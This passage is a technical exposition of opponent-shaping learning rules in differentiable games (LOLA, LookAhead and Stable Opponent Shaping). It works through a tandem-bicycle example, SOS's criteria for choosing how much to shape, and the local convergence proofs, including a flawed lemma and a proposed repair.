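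The economic theory of conjectural variations helps explain why accurate players can settle at such a poor outcome. In models of duopoly, a conjectural variation is a firm's belief about how its rival will respond if the firm changes its own output. *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, by Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, places LOLA, LookAhead and SOS in this older framework. At an equilibrium in this framework, no player's loss changes to first order when that player changes its strategy slightly and accounts for the response it expects. This need not be a Nash equilibrium.

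The accurate riders rest at an equilibrium of this kind. At α = 0.1, each expects the other to retreat by about 0.146 for every unit it pushes. At s = 1.17, pushing harder would raise a rider's loss at a rate of 0.34 per unit, and the other's expected retreat would lower it at the same rate. Neither rider expects to gain by easing off, although both would gain if they eased off together.

### Does this leave the timing to blame?

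Willi and colleagues concluded that inconsistency does not cause LOLA's failure to preserve stable fixed points. Their test does not rule out the timing explanation, because the consistency equations still contain the disputed derivative of player 2's step, f₂, with respect to θ₁. Player 1 knows what step player 2 will take, but it computes this derivative as if changing θ₁ now could still alter that step.

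The remaining case is a player who predicts the opponent's step correctly and holds it constant. Competitive gradient descent, whose simplified linear form is LookAhead, supplies this case. In its full form, the players' joint step f satisfies

f = −α(ξ + H_o f).

Each player responds, to first order, to the step the other actually takes and does not try to change it. Solving for f gives −α(I + αH_o)⁻¹ξ, which is zero whenever ξ is zero. Willi and colleagues showed that higher-order LookAhead converges to this rule when α is small enough. They classify the rule as inconsistent only because their definition of consistency includes the derivative.

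In the tandem game at α = 0.1, the four combinations come out as follows:

| Prediction of the opponent's step | Held constant while differentiating | Differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| Naive step | LookAhead: s = 1, average loss 0 | Exact LOLA: s = 1.31, average loss 0.41 |
| Actual step | Competitive gradient descent: s = 1, average loss 0 | Consistent updates: s = 1.17, average loss 0.20 |

Whether the players stay at the equilibrium depends on the column. Correcting the prediction reduces the loss in the right-hand column and has no effect in the left-hand column. This favours a response expected too soon, rather than a wrong model of the opponent, as the cause.

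However, holding the opponent's step constant corrects the timing but also makes the player ignore its influence on the opponent's later steps. A player that expects the response at the right time may still want to leave the equilibrium, so "too soon" does not quite describe the error.

Suppose rider 1 faces a naive rider at s = 1 and considers its total loss over the next two steps. It pushes forward by δ and then holds its position. On the first step rider 2 does not react, and rider 1's loss rises by δ². On the second step rider 2 retreats by 2αδ, and rider 1's loss is lower than at equilibrium if δ is small. Over both steps, the change in its loss is

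−4αδ + [1 + (1 − 2α)²]δ².

This is negative for small δ. At α = 0.1 the best push is about 0.12, even though rider 1 models both the opponent and the timing correctly. Rider 1 leaves the equilibrium because it can profit from influencing the opponent. LookAhead stays because it doesn't account for that profit. Self-play is harmful because both riders pursue the profit at the same time.

### Two leaders and no follower

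In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) centred their explanation on this conflict. They start from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays its best reply. They argue that LOLA approximates leadership by replacing the follower's best reply with one gradient step. When both players lead, each wrongly expects the other to follow. They call a game non-coincidental if the outcome in which both lead is not a Nash equilibrium.

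In the tandem game, a leading rider 1 expects rider 2 to reply with y = 1 − x, which would give rider 1 a loss of 1 − 2x, so rider 1 pushes as hard as it can. Levi and colleagues limited both forces to between −2 and 3, so a leader chooses 3 and expects a loss of −5. If both riders lead, each has a loss of 30. Levi and colleagues call the gap between the expected and actual loss an "arrogance penalty", which is 35 here.

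They then let each rider choose its objective before the game. A rider could minimise its own loss, the larger of the two losses, or the difference between them, in each case assuming that the other would play a selfish best reply. With either of the last two objectives, it chooses a force of 0.5, and two such riders each have a loss of 0. A leader, which minimises its own loss, does worse whichever objective the other rider chooses: its loss is 30 instead of 11.24 against another leader, and 6.24 instead of 0 against a rider with either of the other objectives.

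Hutter found the opposite incentive when people choose between LOLA and SOS, since LOLA did better against both. The results differ because an SOS rider gives way when a LOLA rider pushes, whereas a rider who has settled on 0.5 does not.

The leadership theory does not fully explain LOLA's failure. Levi and colleagues derive LookAhead as an approximation to the same leader's strategy, yet LookAhead preserves every fixed point. Approximating a leader is therefore not enough to cause the failure; the player must also differentiate through the follower's reply. The theory does help explain why correct beliefs about the size of that reply do not prevent the conflict.

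Willi and colleagues called the arrogance of consistent players a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping, and later work has mostly worked around it. Levi and colleagues proposed a method that tries different objectives over many training episodes and keeps those that serve the player best. In the game of chicken, it learned to act selfishly against naive learners and to use the other objectives against a copy of itself. The method changes what the players optimise, but it does not make a selfish shaping rule preserve equilibria.

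Other methods change how a player represents its opponent or learns to influence it. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the opponent's parameters with its beliefs and recovers LOLA as a special case. The shaping term is still the player's influence on the opponent's state multiplied by the player's stake in that state, and this product need not be zero at a fixed point. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) learns from experience over many episodes how to steer an opponent's training. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* credits it with overcoming LOLA's short-sightedness, but a longer horizon gives a player more reason to seek influence. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* trains an update rule to earn high returns over a run of 100 matches, which does not require the rule to preserve fixed points.

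SOS does not remove the conflict either. Willi and colleagues describe its changes to LOLA as ad hoc corrections that leave the false model of the opponent in place. But SOS can still restore convergence by shrinking the shaping term as the players approach a fixed point.

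## How does SOS decide how much to shape?

SOS starts from the LookAhead update and adds a fraction p of the shaping term, with a new p at every step:

ξ_p = (I − αH_o)ξ − pαχ.

The players then move from θ to θ − αξ_p. This update is a weighted average of LookAhead and LOLA, with weight p on LOLA, so it is LookAhead at p = 0 and LOLA at p = 1. Letcher calls this family of updates p-LOLA, and SOS is p-LOLA with a particular method of choosing p.

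Given p, each player can compute the mixed update on its own by softening LookAhead's stop-gradient. Letcher and colleagues defined a partial stop-gradient, which multiplies a quantity's derivative by a chosen fraction instead of setting it to zero. Player 1 still lowers L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), but counts only a fraction p of the derivative of Δθ₂ with respect to θ₁. The predicted step Δθ₂ is the same for every p, but player 1 in effect assumes that its own move will change that step only p times as much as it would under LOLA.

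### Why p has to change during training

No fixed p above zero preserves equilibria, because part of LOLA's shaping term remains. In the tandem game, riders with a fixed p come to rest at

s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 2α − 2αp).

At α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the riders rest at about 1.14 and each loses 0.16 on average. At p = 0.1, they rest at about 1.03 and lose 0.03. The overshoot disappears only as p goes to zero, where the rule becomes LookAhead, which hardly ever learns to cooperate.

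Letcher rejected letting p decay over time, for example as p = 1/t at step t, because any such schedule is arbitrary. Players would shape each other early in training and converge later, but a slow decay would delay convergence and a fast one would leave them little time to influence each other. A decaying schedule also can't raise p again if the players later reach a region where shaping would help.

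Letcher also considered lowering p whenever the opponent's actual step differs from the predicted one. In the tandem game, a rider who expects the other to retreat but sees the other push instead would become more cautious. He found this ad hoc. It also fails when both players are at rest at an equilibrium. Each correctly predicts that the other will stay put, so the error is zero and p would stay high, even though the shaping term can push the players away from the equilibrium.

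### The algorithm

SOS instead computes p from the players' current position. Write ξ₀ for the LookAhead update, (I − αH_o)ξ, and ⟨u, v⟩ for the inner product of two vectors, which is positive when the angle between them is less than a right angle. Before training, the designer picks two numbers a and b between 0 and 1, and the players start from random parameters. Each step then runs as follows:

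1. Compute ξ, ξ₀ and χ at the current parameters.
2. Compute ⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩. If it is zero or positive, set p₁ = 1. If it is negative, set p₁ to a‖ξ₀‖² / |⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩|, or to 1 if that ratio exceeds 1.
3. If ‖ξ‖ is below b, set p₂ = ‖ξ‖². Otherwise set p₂ = 1.
4. Let p be the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and move the parameters to θ − αξ_p.

The pseudocode of Letcher and colleagues also uses the formula for negative inner products when the inner product is exactly zero, which would cause a division by zero. The list above follows their main text, which uses that formula only for negative inner products.

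Step 2 is the alignment criterion, which keeps the SOS update within a right angle of LookAhead's. If the shaping part −αχ already points to the same side as ξ₀, adding all of it cannot turn the update around, so the players shape at full strength. If it points against ξ₀, the formula limits how much of LookAhead's movement it can cancel:

⟨ξ_p, ξ₀⟩ = ‖ξ₀‖² + p⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩ ≥ (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖².

At a = 0.5, the SOS update moves at least half as far in LookAhead's direction as LookAhead itself does. When the shaping term conflicts with LookAhead, a smaller a keeps the update closer to LookAhead, and a larger a allows more shaping. The criterion does not limit movement perpendicular to ξ₀, so the SOS update can still be much longer than LookAhead's and mostly perpendicular to it.

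Step 3, the proximity criterion, uses the length of ξ to measure how close the players are to a fixed point, and makes p zero there. Letcher squared the length because ‖ξ‖² is smooth at zero, where ‖ξ‖ has a kink. Squaring also makes the slope of p zero at the fixed point, so SOS matches LookAhead to first order there, a property the local convergence proof relies on.

### Why neither criterion is enough

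If SOS used only the proximity criterion, it would preserve every fixed point, but it would be plain LOLA wherever ‖ξ‖ is at least b, with the same false resting points there. In the tandem game at α = 0.1 and b = 0.5, p would be 1 whenever s is more than about 0.18 away from the equilibrium at s = 1. Two riders starting at s = 1.2 would move up to LOLA's resting line at s = 4/3 and stay there.

The alignment criterion removes these resting points. LOLA players rest where ξ₀ − αχ = 0, that is, where the shaping part is exactly −ξ₀. If such a point is not a fixed point of the game, ξ₀ is non-zero there, provided α is small enough for I − αH_o to be invertible. The inner product in step 2 is then −‖ξ₀‖², so the formula gives p₁ = a, whatever the game. With p = a the update is

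ξ_p = ξ₀ − aξ₀ = (1 − a)ξ₀,

and the players move off in LookAhead's direction. If the proximity criterion gives an even smaller p, they move off faster.

Using only the alignment criterion causes a different problem. At a fixed point ξ₀ is zero, so the inner product is zero and p₁ = 1. Two tandem riders at s = 1 would each take LOLA's full push of 0.04 and move to s = 1.08. From there, the criterion would return them toward s = 1, closing 16% of the remaining distance at each step. The riders would therefore approach the equilibrium from above but leave it if they started exactly on it.

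In other games they might not come back, because staying within 90 degrees of a convergent rule does not guarantee convergence. In matching pennies at α = 0.1, for example, the naive update is always within six degrees of LookAhead's, yet only LookAhead converges. Letcher tried many times to construct a game in which the alignment criterion alone fails to converge and did not find one. He could not prove convergence either, so he added the proximity criterion to make the proof possible.

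### SOS in the tandem game

The tandem game is simple enough to work through SOS by hand. For each rider, the LookAhead update at α = 0.1 is 1.6(s − 1) and the shaping part is −0.4s. Below s = 1 both are negative, so both make the rider push harder, and the alignment criterion gives p₁ = 1. Above s = 1 they have opposite signs, and with a = 0.5 the criterion gives p₁ = 2(s − 1)/s, capped at 1. The proximity criterion gives p₂ = 8(s − 1)² once ‖ξ‖ is below b = 0.5.

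The table follows two pairs of riders, one starting on LOLA's resting line and the other below the equilibrium:

| Step | s, starting from 4/3 | p | s, starting from 0.8 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.280 | 0.44 | 0.928 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.235 | 0.38 | 0.954 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.198 | 0.33 | 0.970 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.166 | 0.22 | 0.980 | 0.003 |

The riders who start at 4/3 have p = a = 0.5, as the general argument requires, and their first step takes them to 1.28. The alignment criterion sets p for the first four steps, each half as long as LookAhead's would be. At s = 1.166, the gradient is small enough that the proximity criterion sets p instead.

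The riders who start at 0.8 take one full LOLA step, to 0.928. On the next step p drops to about 0.04 and they reach 0.954. They then approach s = 1 from below, almost as LookAhead players would. A second full LOLA step would have taken them past the equilibrium to 1.025, and further steps towards 4/3.

Letcher and colleagues used the same α, a and b in their experiments, and the SOS players always reached the equilibrium line, s = 1. On this line, one rider's loss is the negative of the other's, so the average loss over many random starts was 0 even though individual riders gained or lost. The result hardly depended on a and b. When the researchers started SOS players at LOLA's resting points, the players left and reached better losses, as the calculation predicts.

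### Running cost

Choosing p adds little computation, since LOLA already computes ξ₀ and χ. SOS needs three more inner products per step: ⟨−αχ, ξ₀⟩, ⟨ξ₀, ξ₀⟩ and ⟨ξ, ξ⟩. The computation they require grows linearly with the number of parameters.

Letcher timed the rules in three iterated games, with 300 runs of 500 steps each:

| Game | SOS | LOLA | LookAhead | Naive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
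| Matching pennies | 170.3 s | 150.4 s | 128.6 s | 101.3 s |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 167.5 s | 149.2 s | 128.3 s | 101.6 s |
| Stag hunt | 166.4 s | 150.7 s | 127.6 s | 102.4 s |

SOS took 10 to 13% longer than LOLA and about 65% longer than naive learning. These games have only five parameters per player, so the times are little guide to how long SOS would take on large networks. The program never builds the matrix H_o, which would be huge for such networks because its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. To get player 1's part of H_oξ, the program takes the dot product of ∇₂L₁ and a stop-gradient copy of ∇₂L₂, then differentiates the result with respect to θ₁. It computes χ in a similar way.

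### One p for everyone, or one each

The inner products and the length of ξ are summed over all players, and every player uses the same p. This is easy when one program trains all the players, as in the experiments, but it is a strong requirement for independent players. A LOLA player already needs derivatives of its opponent's loss. To compute the shared p, it must also know how strongly the opponent is trying to shape it in return. The players must also agree on a and b. Hutter objected that a shared p implicitly assumes global coordination.

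Letcher's thesis uses a variant in which each player i has its own pᵢ. The player applies both criteria to its own part of ξ, ξ₀ and χ, with its own aᵢ and bᵢ. If every player's update is less than 90° from its own LookAhead update, the players' inner products are all positive. Their sum is then positive, so the joint update also meets the shared alignment criterion. Letcher argues that the convergence guarantees still hold, and that the variant may be more flexible because one player can keep shaping after another has stopped.

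Using separate criteria can also result in less shaping. At s = 0.8 in the tandem game, the joint gradient has length 0.57, just above b = 0.5, so the shared p is 1. Each rider's own gradient has length 0.4, which is below b. With separate criteria, each rider would use p = 0.16, and the pair would move to 0.874 instead of 0.928.

A player with a single parameter can only move in the same direction as LookAhead or in the opposite one. The per-player variant keeps each player's update within a right angle of LookAhead's, so Hutter pointed out that such a player can never move opposite to LookAhead, however much it would gain by influencing its opponent.

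This protects the player only if LookAhead itself moves in the right direction. In the game of chicken, Hutter found that SOS players with the first-order update drove straight at each other when the look-ahead rate was high, and Willi and colleagues also saw SOS players crash. If both drivers are going straight, each driver's own gradient favours swerving. But a LookAhead driver expects the other to swerve first, and at a high look-ahead rate the expected change is large enough to make going straight look better. The alignment criterion does not correct this mistake because it compares the update with LookAhead's, not with the naive gradient. SOS can therefore still be arrogant when the error comes from the response term.

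### Two problems with the threshold b

The proximity criterion makes p jump at the threshold, because p₂ is b² just inside it and 1 just outside. At b = 0.1, the value Letcher and colleagues used in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, p₂ jumps from 0.01 to 1. In the tandem game with this b, the threshold below the equilibrium is at s = 0.965. Riders just inside it move forward by 0.012 in their next step, while riders just outside it move about seven times as far, by 0.088, which takes them past the equilibrium to 1.053. The alignment criterion then brings them back, so the jump does no lasting harm in this game.

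The threshold is less reliable when players estimate ξ from noisy samples. The squared length of the estimate is on average the true squared length plus the variance of the noise. With enough noise, its length can stay above b even at the equilibrium, so that the proximity criterion never takes effect.

The other problem is that b has no natural scale. Suppose a designer multiplies every loss by 25 and divides α by 25, for example when switching from the average loss per round to the discounted total in an iterated game with γ = 0.96. Naive learners, LookAhead players and LOLA players take the same steps as before, and the alignment criterion gives the same p₁. But ‖ξ‖ is now 25 times as large, so b = 0.1 has the effect that b = 0.004 had on the old scale, and SOS players keep shaping at full strength much closer to the fixed point. If the designer instead makes the losses small enough, ‖ξ‖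 is below b almost everywhere and the players hardly shape at all. The number of parameters also matters, because ‖ξ‖ grows as more components contribute to it.

Later work has reused the criterion without adjusting for scale. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has each player lower its own loss plus a multiple c of the opponent's, and runs SOS on the modified losses with the original formulas for p. In the tandem game with c = 1, each rider's loss becomes 2s² − 2s, whose gradient changes twice as fast with s as before, so the same b covers a region half as wide. In the full method, the players learn c during training, so the region can change size.

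Setting p₂ to ‖ξ‖²/b², capped at 1, would address both problems. Then p₂ would rise smoothly to 1 at the threshold, and a designer who rescaled the losses could rescale b with them to keep p unchanged. Near a fixed point, p would still shrink with the square of ‖ξ‖, which is all the local convergence proof requires. But the players would shape more inside the threshold, and might converge from a smaller set of starting points.

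Any version still needs a value for b. Letcher found that the value of a matters little in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but that b has to be small, because players who stop shaping too early can settle at a poor equilibrium.

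## Why do LookAhead and SOS converge near a stable fixed point?

Letcher and colleagues stated four theorems about the two rules. All four require a small α, and how small depends on the game and the point in question.

1. LookAhead converges locally to stable fixed points. If H is positive semi-definite and invertible at a fixed point θ̄, then for every small enough α > 0 there is a region around θ̄ from which LookAhead players converge to θ̄.
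2. SOS does the same, for any a and b between 0 and 1.
3. SOS can converge only to fixed points. If SOS players converge to some point, ξ is zero there.
4. Both rules almost surely avoid strict saddles. Every strict saddle has a region around it in which the starting points that lead to the saddle have zero volume, so players who start at random in that region converge to it with probability zero.

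Most of the difficulty is in the theorem about LookAhead, because SOS behaves almost exactly like LookAhead close to a fixed point.

### The inward pull in matching pennies

In matching pennies, L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, naive learners spiral away from the origin, while LookAhead and LOLA players spiral in. At distance r from the origin, a naive step has length αr and is perpendicular to the line to the origin, so it adds α²r² to the squared distance.

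LookAhead adds a second movement, of length α²r, straight towards the origin. This takes 2α²r² off the squared distance and puts only α⁴r² back, so each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − α² + α⁴. LOLA's shaping term adds another inward movement of the same length. At α = 0.5 the differences are large:

| Rule | Factor on squared distance per step | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
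|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1.25 | 9.3 |
| LookAhead | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| LOLA | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The overshoot from naive learning and the inward pull from LookAhead are both proportional to α². To leading order, the pull is twice the overshoot, however small α is. The general proof depends on the same factor of two.

### From a learning rule to eigenvalues

Let F be the map that takes the players' parameters to their values one step later. By Ostrowski's theorem, as given in *Estimating the radius of an attraction ball* (Catinas, 2009), repeated steps converge to a fixed point from any close enough start if F is differentiable at that point and every eigenvalue of its derivative there has modulus below 1.

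Under this condition, a step can still take the players farther from the fixed point. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), about ten times as far from the origin. The iterates shrink only later. If we measure the first coordinate in units of 100, however, the 10 becomes 0.1 and every step shrinks the sum of the coordinates' sizes by at least 40%. Letcher's thesis sketches the proof of Ostrowski's theorem along these lines. When all the eigenvalues have modulus below 1, there is a way to measure distance so that the derivative shrinks every vector. Close to the fixed point, the error from replacing F by its derivative is too small to undo this shrinking.

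For LookAhead, F(θ) = θ − α(I − αH_o)ξ. Differentiating the product gives two terms, and the one that contains the derivative of H_o is multiplied by ξ, which is zero at a fixed point. The derivative of F there is therefore I − αG, where

G = (I − αH_o)H.

Catinas's version of the theorem is useful here because it requires F to be differentiable only at the fixed point. Letcher and colleagues used a version that requires F to be continuously differentiable around that point. F contains second derivatives of the losses, so their version also needs the losses to have third derivatives, which the definition of a differentiable game does not guarantee. F is still differentiable at the fixed point because ξ is zero there and H_o is continuous.

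If a + ib is an eigenvalue of G, then 1 − αa − iαb is an eigenvalue of I − αG, with squared modulus

1 − 2αa + α²(a² + b²).

This is below 1 exactly when α(a² + b²) < 2a, so a must be positive.

For naive learners, H takes the place of G. At a stable fixed point, no eigenvalue of H has a negative real part. If all the real parts are positive, naive learning also converges for small α, and LookAhead is not needed. Naive learning fails when H has a purely imaginary eigenvalue ib, such as ±i in matching pennies, because the corresponding eigenvalue of I − αH has squared modulus 1 + α²b², which is greater than 1. The response term has to give such eigenvalues a positive real part.

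### Why the obvious proofs fail

A close relative of LookAhead has a very short convergence proof. In what Letcher calls symmetric lookahead, each player anticipates its own naive step as well as everyone else's, so that the full H replaces H_o. The matrix to study is then (I − αH)H. If H has an eigenvalue a + ib, this matrix has an eigenvalue with real part

a − αa² + αb².

When a is positive, this expression is also positive for small α. When a is zero, b is nonzero because H is invertible, so the real part is αb², which is positive.

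This argument fails for LookAhead because its players do not anticipate their own step. H_o and H need not share eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues of H do not determine those of (I − αH_o)H.

A shortcut still works for two players with one parameter each. If H has purely imaginary eigenvalues, its diagonal entries sum to zero. Neither entry can be negative at a stable fixed point, so both are zero and H_o equals H, which is the easy case. Otherwise all the eigenvalues of H have positive real parts, and a small enough α keeps those real parts positive. Letcher pointed out that this replaces pages of case analysis by Zhang and Lesser, although their result is global and this one is only local. The shortcut does not extend to larger games, where H can have purely imaginary eigenvalues even though some players' losses curve upwards in their own parameters.

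Another natural idea is to show that uᵀGu is positive for every non-zero vector u, which would force every eigenvalue of G to have a positive real part. Letcher and colleagues ruled this out with a 4 × 4 example. Give four players one parameter each, and let H have the rows

(9, −4, −3, −3), (−2, 1, 2, 1), (−3, 0, 1, 0) and (−3, 1, 2, 1).

This H is invertible and positive semi-definite. If u = (1, 4, 1, −2), then Hu = (−4, 2, −2, 1), uᵀHu = 0 and uᵀGu = −7α. So uᵀGu is negative for every positive α, even though the eigenvalues of G have positive real parts when α is small.

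In the game itself, players displaced from the fixed point by this u first move further away. Their squared distance starts at 22, and one LookAhead step raises it by about 39α², compared with 25α² for a naive step. LookAhead still converges from nearby points, but the ordinary distance to the fixed point doesn't shrink at every step.

### The change of basis

Letcher's solution was to measure distance differently. Let H_d hold the diagonal blocks of H, so that H_o = H − H_d. Then

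G = (I + αH_d)H − αH².

Each diagonal block is the second derivative of one player's loss in its own parameters, so it is symmetric. It is also positive semi-definite, because H is. The matrix I + αH_d therefore has an invertible symmetric square root,

M = (I + αH_d)^(1/2).

Now replace G by M⁻¹GM, which has the same eigenvalues. The first part of G becomes M⁻¹M²HM = MHM, and for any u

uᵀMHMu = (Mu)ᵀH(Mu) ≥ 0.

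So the factor I + αH_d can no longer make the expression negative. The change of basis shrinks a player's coordinates more when its own loss curves more steeply. In the 4 × 4 example, it divides player 1's coordinate by √(1 + 9α) and the others by √(1 + α). In these new coordinates, the displaced players' squared distance from the fixed point falls by about 25α² in one LookAhead step, instead of rising by 39α².

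The proof takes a unit vector u. The remaining second part, −αM⁻¹H²M, contributes −αuᵀH²u plus terms of order α², because M differs from I only by terms of order α. The matrix H is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. Since uᵀAu is always zero, uᵀHu = uᵀSu. The proof then considers two cases.

If uᵀHu > 0, then uᵀM⁻¹GMu equals this positive number plus terms of order α, so it is positive when α is small.

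If uᵀHu = 0, then Su = 0, because S is positive semi-definite. Hence Hu = Au, which is not zero because H is invertible, and Hᵀu = −Au. It follows that −uᵀH²u = ‖Au‖², and

uᵀM⁻¹GMu ≥ α‖Au‖² + terms of order α²,

which is again positive for small α. In matching pennies every vector belongs to the second case, and ‖Au‖² = 1 for every unit vector.

### Two gaps and a repair

The two cases give a limit on α that depends on u, but the theorem requires a single limit that works for all unit vectors. As u approaches a vector with Su = 0, the positive number uᵀHu in the first case shrinks towards zero, and the limit on α may shrink with it. The second case doesn't cover these nearby vectors, because it applies only when Su is exactly 0.

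Letcher and colleagues finish the argument with a general lemma, D.9 in their paper. Let g(α, u) be continuous, with u in a compact set, and suppose that for each u there is some ε_u > 0 such that g(α, u) > 0 whenever 0 < α < ε_u. They claim that a single ε > 0 then works for every u.

The lemma is false. Let g(α, u) = (α − u)² for u in [0, 1]. For u > 0, g is positive whenever 0 < α < u, and for u = 0 it is positive for every α > 0, so the assumption holds. But g is zero whenever u = α, so no ε > 0 keeps g positive for every u in [0, 1] and every α in (0, ε).

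The error is in extending positivity from one u to its neighbours. Continuity allows this for each fixed α, but the range of neighbours can shrink to nothing as α approaches zero. Letcher's thesis contains the same lemma. In a remark after it, he says he considered treating the largest permitted limit on α as a function of u and showing that it has a positive minimum, but he could not prove the continuity property this requires. In the counterexample, this limit equals u for u > 0, so it has no positive minimum.

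A smaller gap concerns the step size. The eigenvalue condition requires α to be below 2a/(a² + b²) for every eigenvalue a + ib of G. The paper treats this bound as fixed, so that a small enough α will satisfy it, but G itself depends on α. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues of G are α ± i, so the bound is 2α/(1 + α²), which shrinks along with α. This bound is still above α whenever α < 1, but if it were α/2, no α would be small enough. Players could avoid the problem by fixing the look-ahead rate and reducing only the learning rate, but the theorem uses one α for both.

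Neither the thesis nor the paper contains a repair, but one argument closes both gaps. Write K = M⁻¹GM. For a unit vector u,

‖u − αKu‖² = 1 − αQ(u), where Q(u) = 2uᵀKu − α‖Ku‖².

If Q(u) is positive for every unit vector, then the linear part of a LookAhead step shrinks all vectors in the new coordinates. All eigenvalues of I − αG then have modulus below 1, as Ostrowski's theorem requires. Expanding Q in powers of α gives

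Q(u) = 2(Mu)ᵀS(Mu) + α[2‖Au‖² − 2‖Su‖² − ‖Hu‖²] + terms of order α².

The terms of order α² are at most Cα² in size, with the same constant C for all unit vectors, because K depends smoothly on α and the vectors all have length 1.

Let σ be the smallest value of ‖Hu‖ over all unit vectors, which is positive because H is invertible. Where Su = 0, we have Au = Hu, so the square bracket equals ‖Hu‖² and is at least σ². By continuity, the bracket stays above σ²/2 for all unit vectors close enough to those with Su = 0. The first term of Q is never negative, so for these vectors

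Q(u) ≥ ασ²/2 − Cα²,

which is positive whenever α < σ²/(2C).

The remaining unit vectors form a closed and bounded set on which uᵀSu is never zero, so uᵀSu has a positive minimum m there. On this set, Q(u) is at least 2m minus a fixed multiple of α, so it is also positive when α is below some limit. If α is below the smaller of the two limits, Q(u) is positive for every unit vector u, so the theorem about LookAhead holds.

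In the square bracket, −‖Hu‖² comes from the naive overshoot and 2‖Au‖² comes from the response term, with the same factor of two as in matching pennies. In that game S = 0 and ‖Hu‖ = 1, so the formula gives a factor of 1 − α² for the squared distance, which agrees with the exact factor up to the α⁴ term.

Letcher used the false lemma again in proving that LOLA converges locally in two-player zero-sum games, and the same repair works there. LOLA's shaping term adds 2‖Hu‖² to the bracket, so the bracket equals 3‖Hu‖² where Su = 0. This matches LOLA's factor of about 1 − 3α² in matching pennies. Fully cooperative games need no repair because their H is symmetric. An invertible positive semi-definite H is then positive definite, so even naive learning converges when α is small.

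### Why SOS inherits the result

SOS adds a shaping term, −pαχ, to the LookAhead update, and its proximity criterion keeps p at or below ‖ξ‖² near a fixed point. The length of ξ is at most proportional to the distance from the fixed point, so p is at most proportional to the square of that distance. When the distance halves, the LookAhead update roughly halves, while the bound on the shaping term falls to a quarter.

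Both p and its gradient, 2Hᵀξ, are zero at the fixed point, so both terms that shaping could add to the derivative of the update vanish, even if χ is large. SOS therefore has the same derivative as LookAhead there, with the same eigenvalues and the same limit on α, and Ostrowski's theorem applies in the same way. The jump in p at the threshold b does not affect this argument, because every fixed point has a neighbourhood in which ‖ξ‖ is below b.

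The argument would fail with p = ‖ξ‖, because the shaping part would then be proportional to α times the distance from the fixed point. When H has purely imaginary eigenvalues, LookAhead's inward pull is of the same order, so shaping could cancel it however small α is.

Matching pennies shows how this caution can slow convergence. At α = 0.5, SOS players outside the threshold have p = 1 and halve their squared distance to the origin at each step, as LOLA players do. Once ‖ξ‖ falls below b, p drops to r². At r = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by about 0.81, the same as LookAhead to two decimal places. LOLA keeps halving it all the way to the origin.

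### Why SOS has no false resting points

Local convergence doesn't determine where players end up if they start further from the fixed point. LOLA, for example, can converge to points where ξ is not zero, as it does in the tandem game. The alignment criterion rules this out for SOS.

Suppose that SOS players converge to a point θ̄. Their steps must shrink to zero, so ξ_p tends to zero along the run. The alignment criterion guarantees at every step that

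⟨ξ_p, ξ₀⟩ ≥ (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖².

Along a convergent run, ξ_p tends to zero and ξ₀ stays bounded, so the left side tends to zero. Since a is less than 1, ξ₀ also tends to zero, and by continuity (I − αH_o)ξ = 0 at θ̄. If α is small enough for I − αH_o to be invertible at θ̄, then ξ is zero there. Letcher and colleagues reached the same conclusion by following the limit of p, which takes more care because p can jump.

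A small α is necessary even for LookAhead. In the tandem game at α = 1/2, I − αH_o is singular and maps every possible value of ξ to zero, so LookAhead riders never leave their starting point.

### Why random starts miss the saddles

At a fixed point where H is negative definite, small steps carry players away in every direction. Letcher showed in his thesis that once players are close to such a point, their distance from it keeps growing, so they cannot converge to it. A strict saddle is harder to handle because it may attract players along some directions while repelling them along others.

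In the common-loss game L₁ = L₂ = xy, players converge to the saddle at the origin only if they start exactly on the diagonal. A random start has probability zero of being there, so the theorem rules out convergence to the saddle, but players who start close to the diagonal can still spend a long time near the saddle. At α = 0.1, each LookAhead step multiplies the anti-diagonal part of the players' position by 1.11, so a part that starts at one millionth needs about 130 steps to grow to 1.

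The stable manifold theorem extends this picture to nonlinear maps. Suppose that F is smooth and invertible near a fixed point, and that its derivative there has at least one eigenvalue with modulus above 1. Then all points whose runs stay close to the fixed point forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have zero volume, like the diagonal in the plane. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) used this theorem to show that gradient descent on a single loss avoids strict saddles from almost every start.

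To apply the theorem to SOS, Letcher and colleagues showed that p equals ‖ξ‖² in a neighbourhood of any fixed point. Close to the point, ‖ξ‖² is smaller than the limit that the alignment criterion places on p, because ‖ξ‖² shrinks with the square of the distance from the point, while the limit shrinks at most in proportion to the distance. SOS is therefore smooth near a saddle if the losses have continuous third derivatives, and its derivative there is I − αG, as for LookAhead.

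At a strict saddle, H has an eigenvalue with negative real part. For small α, G is close to H and also has an eigenvalue a + ib with a < 0. The corresponding eigenvalue of I − αG has squared modulus 1 − 2αa + α²(a² + b²), which is above 1, so at least one direction leads away from the saddle. A small α also makes I − αG invertible, so F is invertible near the saddle.

This argument proves slightly less than the theorem states, because it covers only runs that stay near the saddle. Players might also leave and later land exactly on the surface that leads back to it. Lee and colleagues exclude such returns by requiring the derivative of the map to be invertible everywhere. For gradient descent, this holds if the loss has curvature at most L everywhere and the learning rate is below 1/L.

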